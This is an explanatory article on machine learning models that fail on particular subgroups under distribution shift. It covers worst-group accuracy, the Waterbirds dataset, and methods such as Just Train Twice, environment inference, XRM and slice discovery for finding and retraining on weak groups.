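# Finding the groups on which a trained model fails under distribution shift, and retraining to fix them

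## Why good average accuracy can hide a group that fails

A supervised machine learning model learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones, such as the species in a photograph. The population that supplied the training examples is the source distribution, and the population on which people later use the model is the target distribution. When the two differ (distribution shift), accuracy often falls, usually more for some groups than for others. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. That two-point drop may not matter clinically, but accuracy within some subgroup of patients could fall enough to do harm, and the overall figures would not show it.

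Part of the cause lies in the usual method of training, empirical risk minimization (ERM). It searches for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Each example has the same weight in this sum, so a group of examples matters in proportion to its size. Rare groups add little to the average loss, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, explain, and ERM can therefore reach high overall accuracy while accuracy on those groups stays low. ERM also assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, name healthcare and autonomous driving among the fields where a failure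 of that assumption carries serious risks.

### What happens when the proportions change

A group is any subset of the population on which one can measure accuracy separately. Suppose that 95% of inputs belong to a group on which a model has 3% error, and the other 5% to a group on which it has 40% error. The average error is

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 40% = 4.85%.

Now let the two groups become equally common in the target. The average error becomes

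0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 40% = 21.5%.

The model and its error on each group stay the same, but the average error rises by 0.37 percentage points for every percentage point of the population that moves from the easy group to the hard one.

The same figures show why training to minimize average error does little for the small group. Halving that group's error, from 40% to 20%, lowers the average error by one percentage point, and so does cutting the large group's error from 3% to just under 2%.

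A change of this kind, in which the groups stay the same but their proportions differ, is a subpopulation shift. In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues write the source as a weighted mixture of group distributions, Σ α_g P_g, and the target as a mixture of the same distributions with different weights, Σ β_g P_g. Usually nobody knows the target weights β in advance, so one cautious response is to prepare for the worst possible weights. A weighted average of the group errors can't exceed the largest group error, so the worst weights put the whole population into the group with the highest error. Preparing for every possible mixture therefore means improving the worst group.

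The standard measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over a stated list of groups. In the example it is 60%. Overall accuracy cannot drop below that figure, however the group proportions change, as long as the list covers the whole target population and the contents of each group stay the same. Jo and colleagues doubt that the contents stay the same for small groups in particular, because a handful of training examples may be a poor sample of the group they came from.

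### Waterbirds

Most research on this problem uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or pelican, or a landbird. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The four groups are the combinations of bird type and background.

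| Bird | Background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

The background is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every image in the two small groups.

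When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these data with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst group. Its accuracy on the training images was 100% in every group. The network had fitted the few waterbirds on land in the training set but had not learned a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

Later figures for ERM vary with the details of training. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 93.6% on average and 74.9% on the worst group. Its average is not quite comparable with that of Sagawa and colleagues, who weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set because the test set divides each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer use plain accuracy over the test images. The gap also appears in large general-purpose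 models. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that was not trained on the Waterbirds task and was prompted to ignore the background, scored 86.5% on average and 70.6% on the worst group.

The groups in Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, are known because its makers chose them. In practice, the group that matters may not have been recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 (0.5 is chance). A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. About 80% of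 the positive test cases had a drain, so treated patients dominated the overall score, although untreated patients are the ones in danger.

### Shifts in the inputs and shifts in their meaning

A target can differ from a source in ways other than changed proportions. Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation of label to input stays the same, from conditional shift, in which that relation changes. Conditional shift is also called concept shift, outcome shift or Y|X shift, where Y is the label and X is the input. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) illustrate covariate shift with a model trained on younger patients and then applied to an older population. Their example of conditional shift is a revised treatment protocol that changes the outcomes of patients with the same features.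 They add that real shifts in healthcare more often than not combine several types.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Its owners try reweighting the data, but this hardly helps because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The owners needed to calibrate the measurements instead.

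Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, calculate how much of a drop in performance comes from each of three causes. Their opening example is a model that predicts employment from census data, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data can help. People with the same recorded characteristics may also be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia, which calls for new labels from Maryland or additional variables. Finally, Maryland may have people of kinds that were rare or missing in West Virginia, in which case the natural step is to survey them.

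How often conditional shift occurs depends on the type of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains that it is common in tabular data because tables often lack variables that affect the outcome, whereas people label a given photograph in much the same way everywhere. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) observes that benchmarks implicitly concentrate on covariate shift, and that findings from them can fail to hold when the relation between input and label changes.

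Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a change in the relation between input and label also depends on how the input is represented. A neural network converts each input into a vector, called its embedding, which is usually taken from the layer before the last. The final layer computes the prediction from that vector. In Waterbirds, the whole image determines the label regardless of the background, so a new mix of backgrounds is a covariate shift. But if the embedding mostly encodes the background, the relation between embedding and label changes with the mix. Cai and colleagues allow for this, since their calculation can be run on a network's embeddings instead of the raw inputs.

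The problem is harder when the target contains whole domains that the source lacks. A domain is a setting from which data come, such as a country, a hospital or a camera. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests a closely related case, in which familiar classes contain new subpopulations. A model might learn the class "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to classify Dalmatians. The accuracy of standard models fell by more than 30% in most cases. People doing a simplified version of the task lost very little accuracy, so the new images evidently still contained enough information to identify the class.

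### What a practitioner may have to work with

Methods for finding and repairing weak groups differ in the information they need, and four situations are common. In the table, "held-out" data is labelled data kept out of the first round of training, and a validation set is held-out data used to tune a model or choose between models.

| Available information | What it makes possible | What remains unknown |
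|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data only | Measuring errors on held-out source examples | Which inputs the target contains |
| Unlabelled target inputs as well | Seeing where target inputs differ from source inputs | Whether predictions on the target are correct |
| A few target labels, or weak ones | A rough estimate of target error | Error in groups with very few labelled examples |
| Group labels on a validation set | Computing worst-group accuracy for the listed groups | Groups missing from the list |

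The last situation can occur together with any of the others. Lacking group labels is different from lacking target labels, and a method that works in one case may be useless in the other. A hospital could have target labels without group labels if it had a confirmed diagnosis for every new patient but no record of who had a chest drain. It could also know which scanner made each new image, which is a group label, but have no diagnoses yet.

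Target labels can be useful even when they are few or incomplete. Cai and colleagues consider a practitioner who has enough labels from Maryland to evaluate a model there but too few to train one. A weak label gives partial information about the true answer, for example a set of possibilities that contains it. *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (Ali, Cauchois and Duchi, 2022) describes a shop that uses a model to rank the brands it might stock. When a customer buys one brand of milk, the shop learns something about the right ranking, but not all of it.

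Another reason group labels are expensive is that someone has to decide what the groups are and then mark each example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that to add group labels to comments for a model that detects toxic language, annotators must record every demographic identity each comment mentions. Their method trains without group labels and needs them only for a much smaller validation set.

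Even a small validation set with group labels can make a large difference. *SAGE* (2026) reports results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender. There, the method of Liu and colleagues has a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% with group labels on the validation set and 40.6% with no group labels. Some methods that need no group labels on the training set use the validation set for more than choosing between versions of the network. ProME, the method of Wang and colleagues, also uses it to fit the network's final layer.

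The Waterbirds validation set also has more images from the rare groups than a real one would. It has 1,199 images, with each type of bird divided equally between land and water backgrounds. A random sample of that size from a population like the training set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning a model for worst-group accuracy on such a skewed sample would probably be harder and noisier.

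### Two goals

A practitioner repairing a model may want better accuracy on known weak groups, such as waterbirds on land, or lower out-of-domain error, meaning error on data from domains absent from the training set. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, uses different measures for the two goals. It usually reports results on the worst domain when the test domains also occur in training, and average error over the new data when the test domains are new.

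One of their datasets involves both goals. The task is to identify land use from satellite images. The test images come from later years than the training images, so the model is tested on new domains, but they cover the same regions of the world, so it is also tested on known groups. In their opening illustration, a model has 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

On Waterbirds, a model does much worse on a group that is missing from the training data than on one that is rare. Roder and Schweighofer repeated their experiment after removing the 240 training images in which bird and background disagree. Worst-group accuracy under ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, and it also fell sharply under most of the repair methods they tried. A method cannot give extra weight to the 56 images of waterbirds on land once they have been removed. Success on weak groups in the training data is therefore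 poor evidence that a method will work for a hospital or country missing from that data, and a claim about out-of-domain error needs test data from such a place.

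## Flagging hard examples from the model's own errors on labelled training data

A practitioner with labelled source data but no group labels can see which training examples a model gets wrong. A spurious feature that a model relies on, such as the background in Waterbirds, is called a shortcut. A model that relies on a shortcut should make most of its errors on minority examples, which are those where the shortcut points to the wrong label.

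The approach relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complex ones. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) tracked a network as it trained on Waterbirds and found that its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. So for a while the network classifies mainly by background and misclassifies many of the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

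### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, turns this observation into a procedure:

1. Train a first model by ERM for a limited number of epochs, T. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)
2. Run that model on the same training examples and collect all those it misclassifies. They form the flagged set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each flagged example λ times and every other example once.
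4. Train a second model on the new set by ERM, and use only this one.

The second model therefore minimizes

λ × Σ (loss on flagged examples) + Σ (loss on all other examples),

and λ = 1 gives ordinary ERM. Liu and colleagues chose T and λ for the best worst-group accuracy on the group-labelled validation set.

The JTT paper tests JTT on four datasets and compares it with group DRO, a method that needs a group label for every training example and minimizes the loss on the worst group. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

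| Dataset and task | Shortcut | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Negation words | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mentions of demographic identities | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

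On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Its average accuracy was somewhat lower than ERM's, most of all on CelebA, where it fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. On CivilComments, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments alone does about as well as group DRO, so JTT's result there is weaker evidence that the flags help than it looks.

Two further experiments on Waterbirds help to explain the gain. When Liu and colleagues replaced every flagged image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the gain evidently depended on the mix of groups in the flagged set and hardly at all on the particular images. They also tried updating the flagged set during the second round of training, using the second model's current errors. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs, but only 77.1% when they did so every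 10. Liu and colleagues leave the cause open. One plausible reason is that minority examples drop out of the set as soon as the second model begins to get them right, and so lose the extra weight that was helping.

### How many of the flags are right

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) derives the share of minority examples among the first model's errors. Suppose a task has two classes and a shortcut with two values, one for each class. The strength of the spurious correlation, r, is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and e is how often the first model's prediction disagrees with the shortcut.

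On a majority example the shortcut gives the right answer, so the model errs only when it departs from the shortcut, with probability e. On a minority example the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so the model errs whenever it follows the shortcut, with probability 1 − e. Majority errors then make up e × r of all examples, and minority errors make up (1 − e) × (1 − r). The minority's share of the errors is

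(1 − e)(1 − r) / [e r + (1 − e)(1 − r)].

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, with r = 0.95 and e = 0.02. The model misclassifies 490 of the 500 minority examples and 190 of the 9,500 majority examples. Minority examples therefore make up 72% of the 680 flagged examples, compared with 5% of the whole training set.

If each flagged example gets a weight of 20, the minority's total weight becomes 490 × 20 + 10 = 9,810, and the majority's becomes 190 × 20 + 9,310 = 13,110. The minority's share of the total weight rises from 5% to about 43%.

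The result is sensitive to e. At e = 0.05, the majority and the minority each contribute 475 errors, so only half of the flagged examples are from the minority. At e = 0.5, when the predictions are unrelated to the shortcut, only 5% of the errors are from the minority, which is no better than picking examples at random.

Real flagged sets are less pure than the one in the example. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' flagged set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Their figures for the other groups imply that the two minority groups together made up about 46% of it. Nearly all the rest were waterbirds on water, for which the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that label imbalance is the cause. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so the first model may misclassify them more often whatever the background.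 The formula does not account for this because it uses a single value of e for both classes.

On CelebA, the flagged set contained 94.7% of the blond men, the worst group, but they made up only 9.4% of the set. About three quarters of the flagged examples were blond women, who also belong to the rarer class.

Such extra flags can help. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the flagged set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT seems to correct for both a rare class and a shortcut.

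### Environment inference

JTT gives every misclassified example the same extra weight, fixed in advance. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) instead divides the whole training set into two parts, called environments, and leaves the weighting to a later method. It aims to make the shortcut reliable in one environment and unreliable in the other.

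EIIL starts from a reference model, usually trained by ERM, and freezes it. It assigns each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, then adjusts these probabilities to make the reference model fit the two environments as inconsistently as possible. It measures this inconsistency by how quickly the loss within an environment would change if all the model's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. Suppose the reference model uses only the background to classify birds. More confident predictions would lower the loss on birds on their usual background, while less confident predictions would lower it on birds on the wrong background. The measure is therefore largest when the environments separate these two kinds of image, and Creager and colleagues prove that this split is optimal for a model that uses only the shortcut.

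The last step trains a new model on the inferred environments, for example with group DRO. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the true groups. The baselines differ from those of Liu and colleagues, so one can't tell from these figures which method is better.

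EIIL and JTT sometimes flag the same examples. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues replaced EIIL's search over probabilities with a faster rule, and the two environments it found were the reference model's correct and incorrect predictions. EIIL differed from JTT there in the second round of training, because group DRO keeps adjusting the weights of the two groups while JTT holds them fixed.

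### Cross-mistakes between twin networks

Both methods work best when the first model has learned the shortcut and little else, so the practitioner has to decide when to stop training it. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results from JTT when they stopped between 40 and 60 epochs, and worse results outside that range. They found the range using group labels, which the practitioner lacks.

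*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) introduces cross-risk minimization (XRM), which is designed to avoid this. XRM evaluates each example with a network that was not trained on it, and it pushes the networks to rely more on the shortcut.

The method splits the training data into random halves and trains one of two identical networks, the twins, on each half. Every training example is therefore held out from one twin. A network can memorize a waterbird on land that it trains on, but it can't memorize one that it never sees. During training, whenever the twin that did not train on an example confidently predicts a different label, XRM may replace the example's label with that prediction. With K classes and a predicted probability p, the chance of replacement is

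(p − 1/K) × K/(K − 1).

For two classes, the probability of changing the label is 2p − 1, where p is the model's confidence in its prediction. The label therefore changes 80% of the time at 90% confidence and never at 50%.

Deliberately replacing labels removes the evidence against the shortcut, so each twin relies on it more and makes the other do the same. Pezeshki and colleagues explain that twins trained without this step would classify around half of the minority examples correctly, so their errors would miss those examples.

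After training, XRM compares both twins' predictions with the original labels. It puts an example in one environment if either twin gets it wrong and in the other if both get it right. It sorts validation examples by the same rule. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' settings without group labels, by taking those with the most changed labels at the end of training.

Across the four datasets in the table above, group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups and 80.6% with human group labels. JTT without group labels on the validation set averaged 58.9%. But XRM's groups don't suit every way of retraining. When Pezeshki and colleagues cut all groups in CivilComments down to equal size, they got 44.6% with XRM's groups, 71.1% with human ones and 65.4% with the class labels alone.

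### Work from 2026

More recent methods also assume that minority examples behave differently during training, but they use the flags in other ways or get them from a different source.

The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues, from June 2026, make the flag part of the model's output. A network first learns the two classes as usual. The training procedure splits each class into an "easy" branch, for the examples the network classified correctly, and a "hard" branch, for the rest. The network then learns to predict both class and branch, with a separate output for each of the four combinations, and the procedure can repeat the split. For a new image, the highest output gives both a class and a branch, so a user can see whether the model treated a bird as a hard case, which JTT's second model doesn't show.

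On Waterbirds, after one split, 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land went to the hard branches. In the easy branches were 92.3% of the landbirds on land and 89.5% of the waterbirds on water. On CelebA, 73.3% of blond men went to the hard branch of their class. Garg and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy with that of earlier methods, mostly using figures from earlier papers.

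| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| JTT | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The trees thus did better than JTT with less information. On a version of the MNIST handwritten digits where colour is the shortcut, they did slightly worse (72.9% against 74.5%), though ERM scored zero.

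*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) proposes a signal that needs no early stopping. Once a network has fitted all its training data, it makes no errors there to collect. Kumar argues that the network still classifies most images by a shared rule and has memorized the exceptions one by one, and that memorized answers are more fragile. Kumar therefore blurs each training image, flags it if the predicted class changes, and retrains with a sampler that draws equally often from the flagged and unflagged images of each class.

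The next table compares Kumar's flags with JTT's on the same training set. The JTT column is derived from the recall, precision and group figures that Liu and colleagues report.

| Group | Images | Flagged by JTT | Flagged by blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 37% | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 87.5% | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 13% | 3.5% |

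Blurring found 70% of all minority images, compared with about 49% for JTT, which had flagged few of the landbirds on water. But only 37% of the images Kumar's method flagged were minority images, because even a low false-alarm rate produces about 255 false alarms among 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same sampler used the true groups.

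These results come from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar did not compare the signal with other methods under matched conditions or vary the amount of blur. That amount could matter a lot because it determines how many predictions change, much as T determines how many errors JTT can use. The kind of perturbation may matter too. Blur removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour, so it obscures the bird while leaving a water background recognizable. If the shortcut were a fine texture and the true feature a coarse shape, blurring might flag the majority instead.

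### When the flags mislead

If the first model trains for too long, it also fits the minority examples, leaving JTT no errors to flag. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues fit the minority examples in Waterbirds. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models often classified every minority training example correctly, but some misclassified almost all minority test examples.

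The reverse problem arises when the network learns the shortcut slowly, because it then learns part of the true feature at the same time. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested this with two versions of a dataset in which the task is to recognize a type of scene and the shortcut is an added object. In the easy version, recreational scenes usually contain a golf ball. In the hard version, the object may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so the network takes longer to learn the association. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5% on the easy version, close to the 64.4% from balancing the true groups. On the hard version, JTT fell to 55.8%, while EIIL reached 65.9% and balancing the true groups gave 69.9%. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that the inference methods placed many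 more minority examples in the majority on the hard version.

Fazla and Hashemi give a condition under which early errors do single out the minority. In a simplified mathematical model of training, it is

(strength of the shortcut) × (2r − 1) > (strength of the true feature).

With r = 0.95 the multiplier is 0.9, so a shortcut only slightly stronger than the true feature is enough. With r = 0.6 the multiplier is 0.2, and the shortcut must be more than five times as strong. When the condition holds, the expected loss early in training is above log 2 (the loss of a coin-flip guess) for every minority example and below it for every majority example. Early loss therefore reflects whether the background matches the bird and is a poor measure of how hard the bird itself is to recognize. For this reason, Fazla and Hashemi train one network to capture the shortcut and another to capture what remains,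 and score the difficulty of each part separately. They report that ordinary ERM on a tenth of the Waterbirds training images, selected with these scores, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over ERM.

#### Wrong labels

A model that correctly classifies a landbird appears to make an error if the bird is mislabelled as a waterbird. If 5% of the labels in the earlier set of 10,000 examples (r = 0.95, e = 0.02) are flipped at random and the first model's predictions stay the same, those predictions differ from the recorded labels on 466 minority examples and 646 majority ones. The share of flagged examples that belong to the minority falls from 72% to 42%.

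The flagged set also contains 466 mislabelled examples, nearly all from the majority, and reweighting increases their influence on training. With a weight of 20, mislabelled examples account for about 30% of the total weight in the second round of training, although they are only 5% of the data.

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) reports that mislabelling 10% of the examples was enough to impair methods of this kind on Waterbirds and CelebA. It proposes flagging the examples on which the model is most uncertain instead of those it gets wrong. Uncertainty depends on the predicted probabilities, not the recorded label, so a typical landbird with the wrong label will not necessarily be flagged. This works only if the first model has not memorized the wrong labels, so the paper uses a loss function that makes memorization less likely.

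A loss that makes the model resist wrong labels is not enough if the method still flags the model's errors. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) points out that such a model will disagree with the wrong labels, so the method will flag those examples. The paper proposes correcting the labels first, using those of similar examples.

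In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026), Jo, Kim and colleagues show that this correction works much less well when the wrong labels are concentrated in minority groups. Their own method, POTER, compares the training set with a small group-labelled validation set that gives minority groups extra weight, instead of using the model's errors. It gives more weight to training examples whose embeddings resemble those of validation examples with the same label. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird resembles few real waterbirds, so it tends to get little weight. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) similarly estimates how each example affects performance on a clean set with group labels. Its worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the other held-out labels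 were flipped. Both methods solve much of the noise problem by relying on clean group labels, which JTT's training steps were designed not to need.

#### Hard groups without a shortcut

Some examples are hard because they are ambiguous, lack the relevant information, or belong to a rare type. Errors alone don't distinguish these causes. On MultiNLI, where ERM makes errors in every group, the worst group appeared in JTT's flagged set at only 2.2 times its usual rate, compared with 15.9 times on Waterbirds.

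Even flagging the right examples may not raise worst-group accuracy. In one of Garg and colleagues' datasets, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the hard group is the digit 8, which has only a twentieth of its usual number of training examples. Their tree sent 71.4% of the 8s to the hard branch, but worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, no better than ERM's 93.9%. They also warn that sorting by difficulty fails if the minority's features are easy to learn.

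A deeper problem is that the simple feature may be the right one. Pezeshki and colleagues built two datasets of coloured digits with indistinguishable pooled training data, in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. In the first dataset, the link between colour and label breaks down at test time, and XRM followed by group DRO scored 71%, against 37% for ERM. In the second, the link between shape and label breaks down instead, and XRM scored 57%, against 85% for ERM. No method can determine from the pooled training data which link will break, so the practitioner has to know something else about the task, such as that a bird remains a waterbird when it stands on land.

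## Grouping errors into slices that a person can describe

A flagged set, such as the one JTT builds from a model's errors, is only a list of examples. A training program can give those examples more weight, but someone who wants to collect more images of the right kind, or warn doctors about certain patients, needs to know what they have in common. A slice is a group whose members share something a person can describe, and slice discovery methods search for slices on which a model does badly.

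In the collapsed-lung example, a radiologist found the weak slice, patients without a chest drain, by hand. An automatic method has to find a group that has a high error rate and is coherent, meaning that one description fits its members. These aims can conflict. A model's worst errors may have nothing in common, and a group that is easy to describe, such as X-rays taken from the side, may have a low error rate.

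### Clusters within each class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduce GEORGE, which looks for hidden groups among examples with the same label. They argue that if collapsed lungs with and without drains had the same distribution of embeddings, the model would be equally accurate on both, because it predicts from the embedding alone. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the embeddings differ, and a larger gap should make the groups easier to separate. GEORGE has four steps:

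1. Train a model by ERM and compute the embedding of every training example.
2. Compress the embeddings to a few dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that keeps similar examples close together.
3. Cluster each class separately. GEORGE chooses the number of clusters with the Silhouette score, which is high when examples lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one.
4. Split the clusters further to recover small groups that the first pass missed, and discard the splits that look spurious.

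The clusters can then serve as groups for group DRO. To see what the clusters contained, Sohoni and colleagues compared them with groups that people had already labelled. At least 70% of their runs matched or improved on the figures below.

| Hidden group | Group's share of its class | Group's share of the best-matching cluster | Share of the group that the cluster contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
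| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |

The clusters contained most of each group but also many other examples. Only 19% of the images in the "waterbirds on land" cluster belonged to that group, and about four in five showed waterbirds on water, so someone looking through the cluster could easily fail to see which group it represented. Accuracy on the worst cluster would still have shown a practitioner that there was a problem, though not how bad it was. For the ERM model on Waterbirds, it was 76.8%, compared with a true worst-group accuracy of 63.3% and an overall accuracy of 97.3%.

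The skin lesions are the more interesting case because the clusters revealed a subgroup that the original grouping had missed. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. Sohoni and colleagues had treated the images without a patch as one group, but GEORGE split them in 70% of runs. In those runs, at least 77% of the images in one new cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy. The ERM model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 on images without a patch and 0.875 on the biopsy cases. A clinic that set the model's decision threshold from the overall figures would miss more cancers than it expected among the biopsy cases, which doctors also find difficult.

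### Clustering by appearance and error together

GEORGE clusters examples mainly by similarity and only afterwards checks which clusters have high error. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding each example's loss to its embedding as one more number often fails to steer the clustering towards errors, probably because the many other numbers outweigh the loss.

Spotlight, an earlier method by d'Eon and colleagues, searches the embedding space for a region where the average loss is high. The region must have a minimum size, typically 2% of the held-out data, so that the search doesn't settle on a few examples with very high loss. But a missed collapsed lung and a false alarm can both have high loss, so Spotlight can put them in the same region.

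Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, models the true label and the prediction separately. It assumes that every held-out example comes from one of several slices. Within a slice, the embeddings z follow a normal distribution, and the true label y and predicted label ŷ each have their own probabilities. Domino chooses the slices that maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(zᵢ | slice j) × [P(yᵢ | slice j) × P(ŷᵢ | slice j)]^γ,

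where i runs over the examples and j over the slices. The weight γ sets the balance between coherence and error. At γ = 0 the labels and predictions drop out, and Domino clusters by appearance alone.

Suppose an image's embedding is 100 times more probable under slice A than under slice B, but its label and prediction together are twice as probable under B. If the slices are equally common, then at γ = 1 the model assigns A 50 times the probability of B. At γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues use, the factor of 2 becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so B is about 10 times more probable than A. They advise lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the slices don't have high error.

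The formula scores groups of correct predictions as highly as groups of errors. Domino therefore fits 25 slices and returns those in which the proportions of true and predicted labels differ most. That difference would be zero in a slice with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Domino keeps the two kinds of error apart by starting each slice from examples that have the same true label and the same predicted label.

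To name a slice, Domino needs a model that embeds images and text in the same space. For ordinary photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues use CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Subtracting the class average keeps Domino from describing a slice of misclassified gulls as "a photo of a bird".

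#### How well Domino recovers known slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with at least one known slice on which a model does badly. They took the ten examples that a method assigned most strongly to a discovered slice and measured the share that belonged to the known slice, a score called precision at ten. When a method returned several slices, they used the best match. Their method, Domino, identified the known slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

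Part of the improvement came from the embeddings. With photographs and trained models, CLIP's embeddings gave a precision almost 15 points higher than the embeddings of the classifier under test, which GEORGE normally uses. The gap was much smaller when the model's errors came from a spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them in its embedding, but one that ignores a rare disease need not represent that disease.

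Sorting the examples by true and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model on these correlation slices. In such cases the errors already identify much of the weak group, as in error-based flagging, so clustering adds little. Domino did better than the simple method on rare groups and groups with many wrong labels.

### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

If every example comes with recorded attributes, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner, a program can check the error rate for each combination. The result needs no interpretation because the attributes already describe the slice. The difficulty is the number of combinations. CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes give about 1.5 million possible slices with up to four conditions each.

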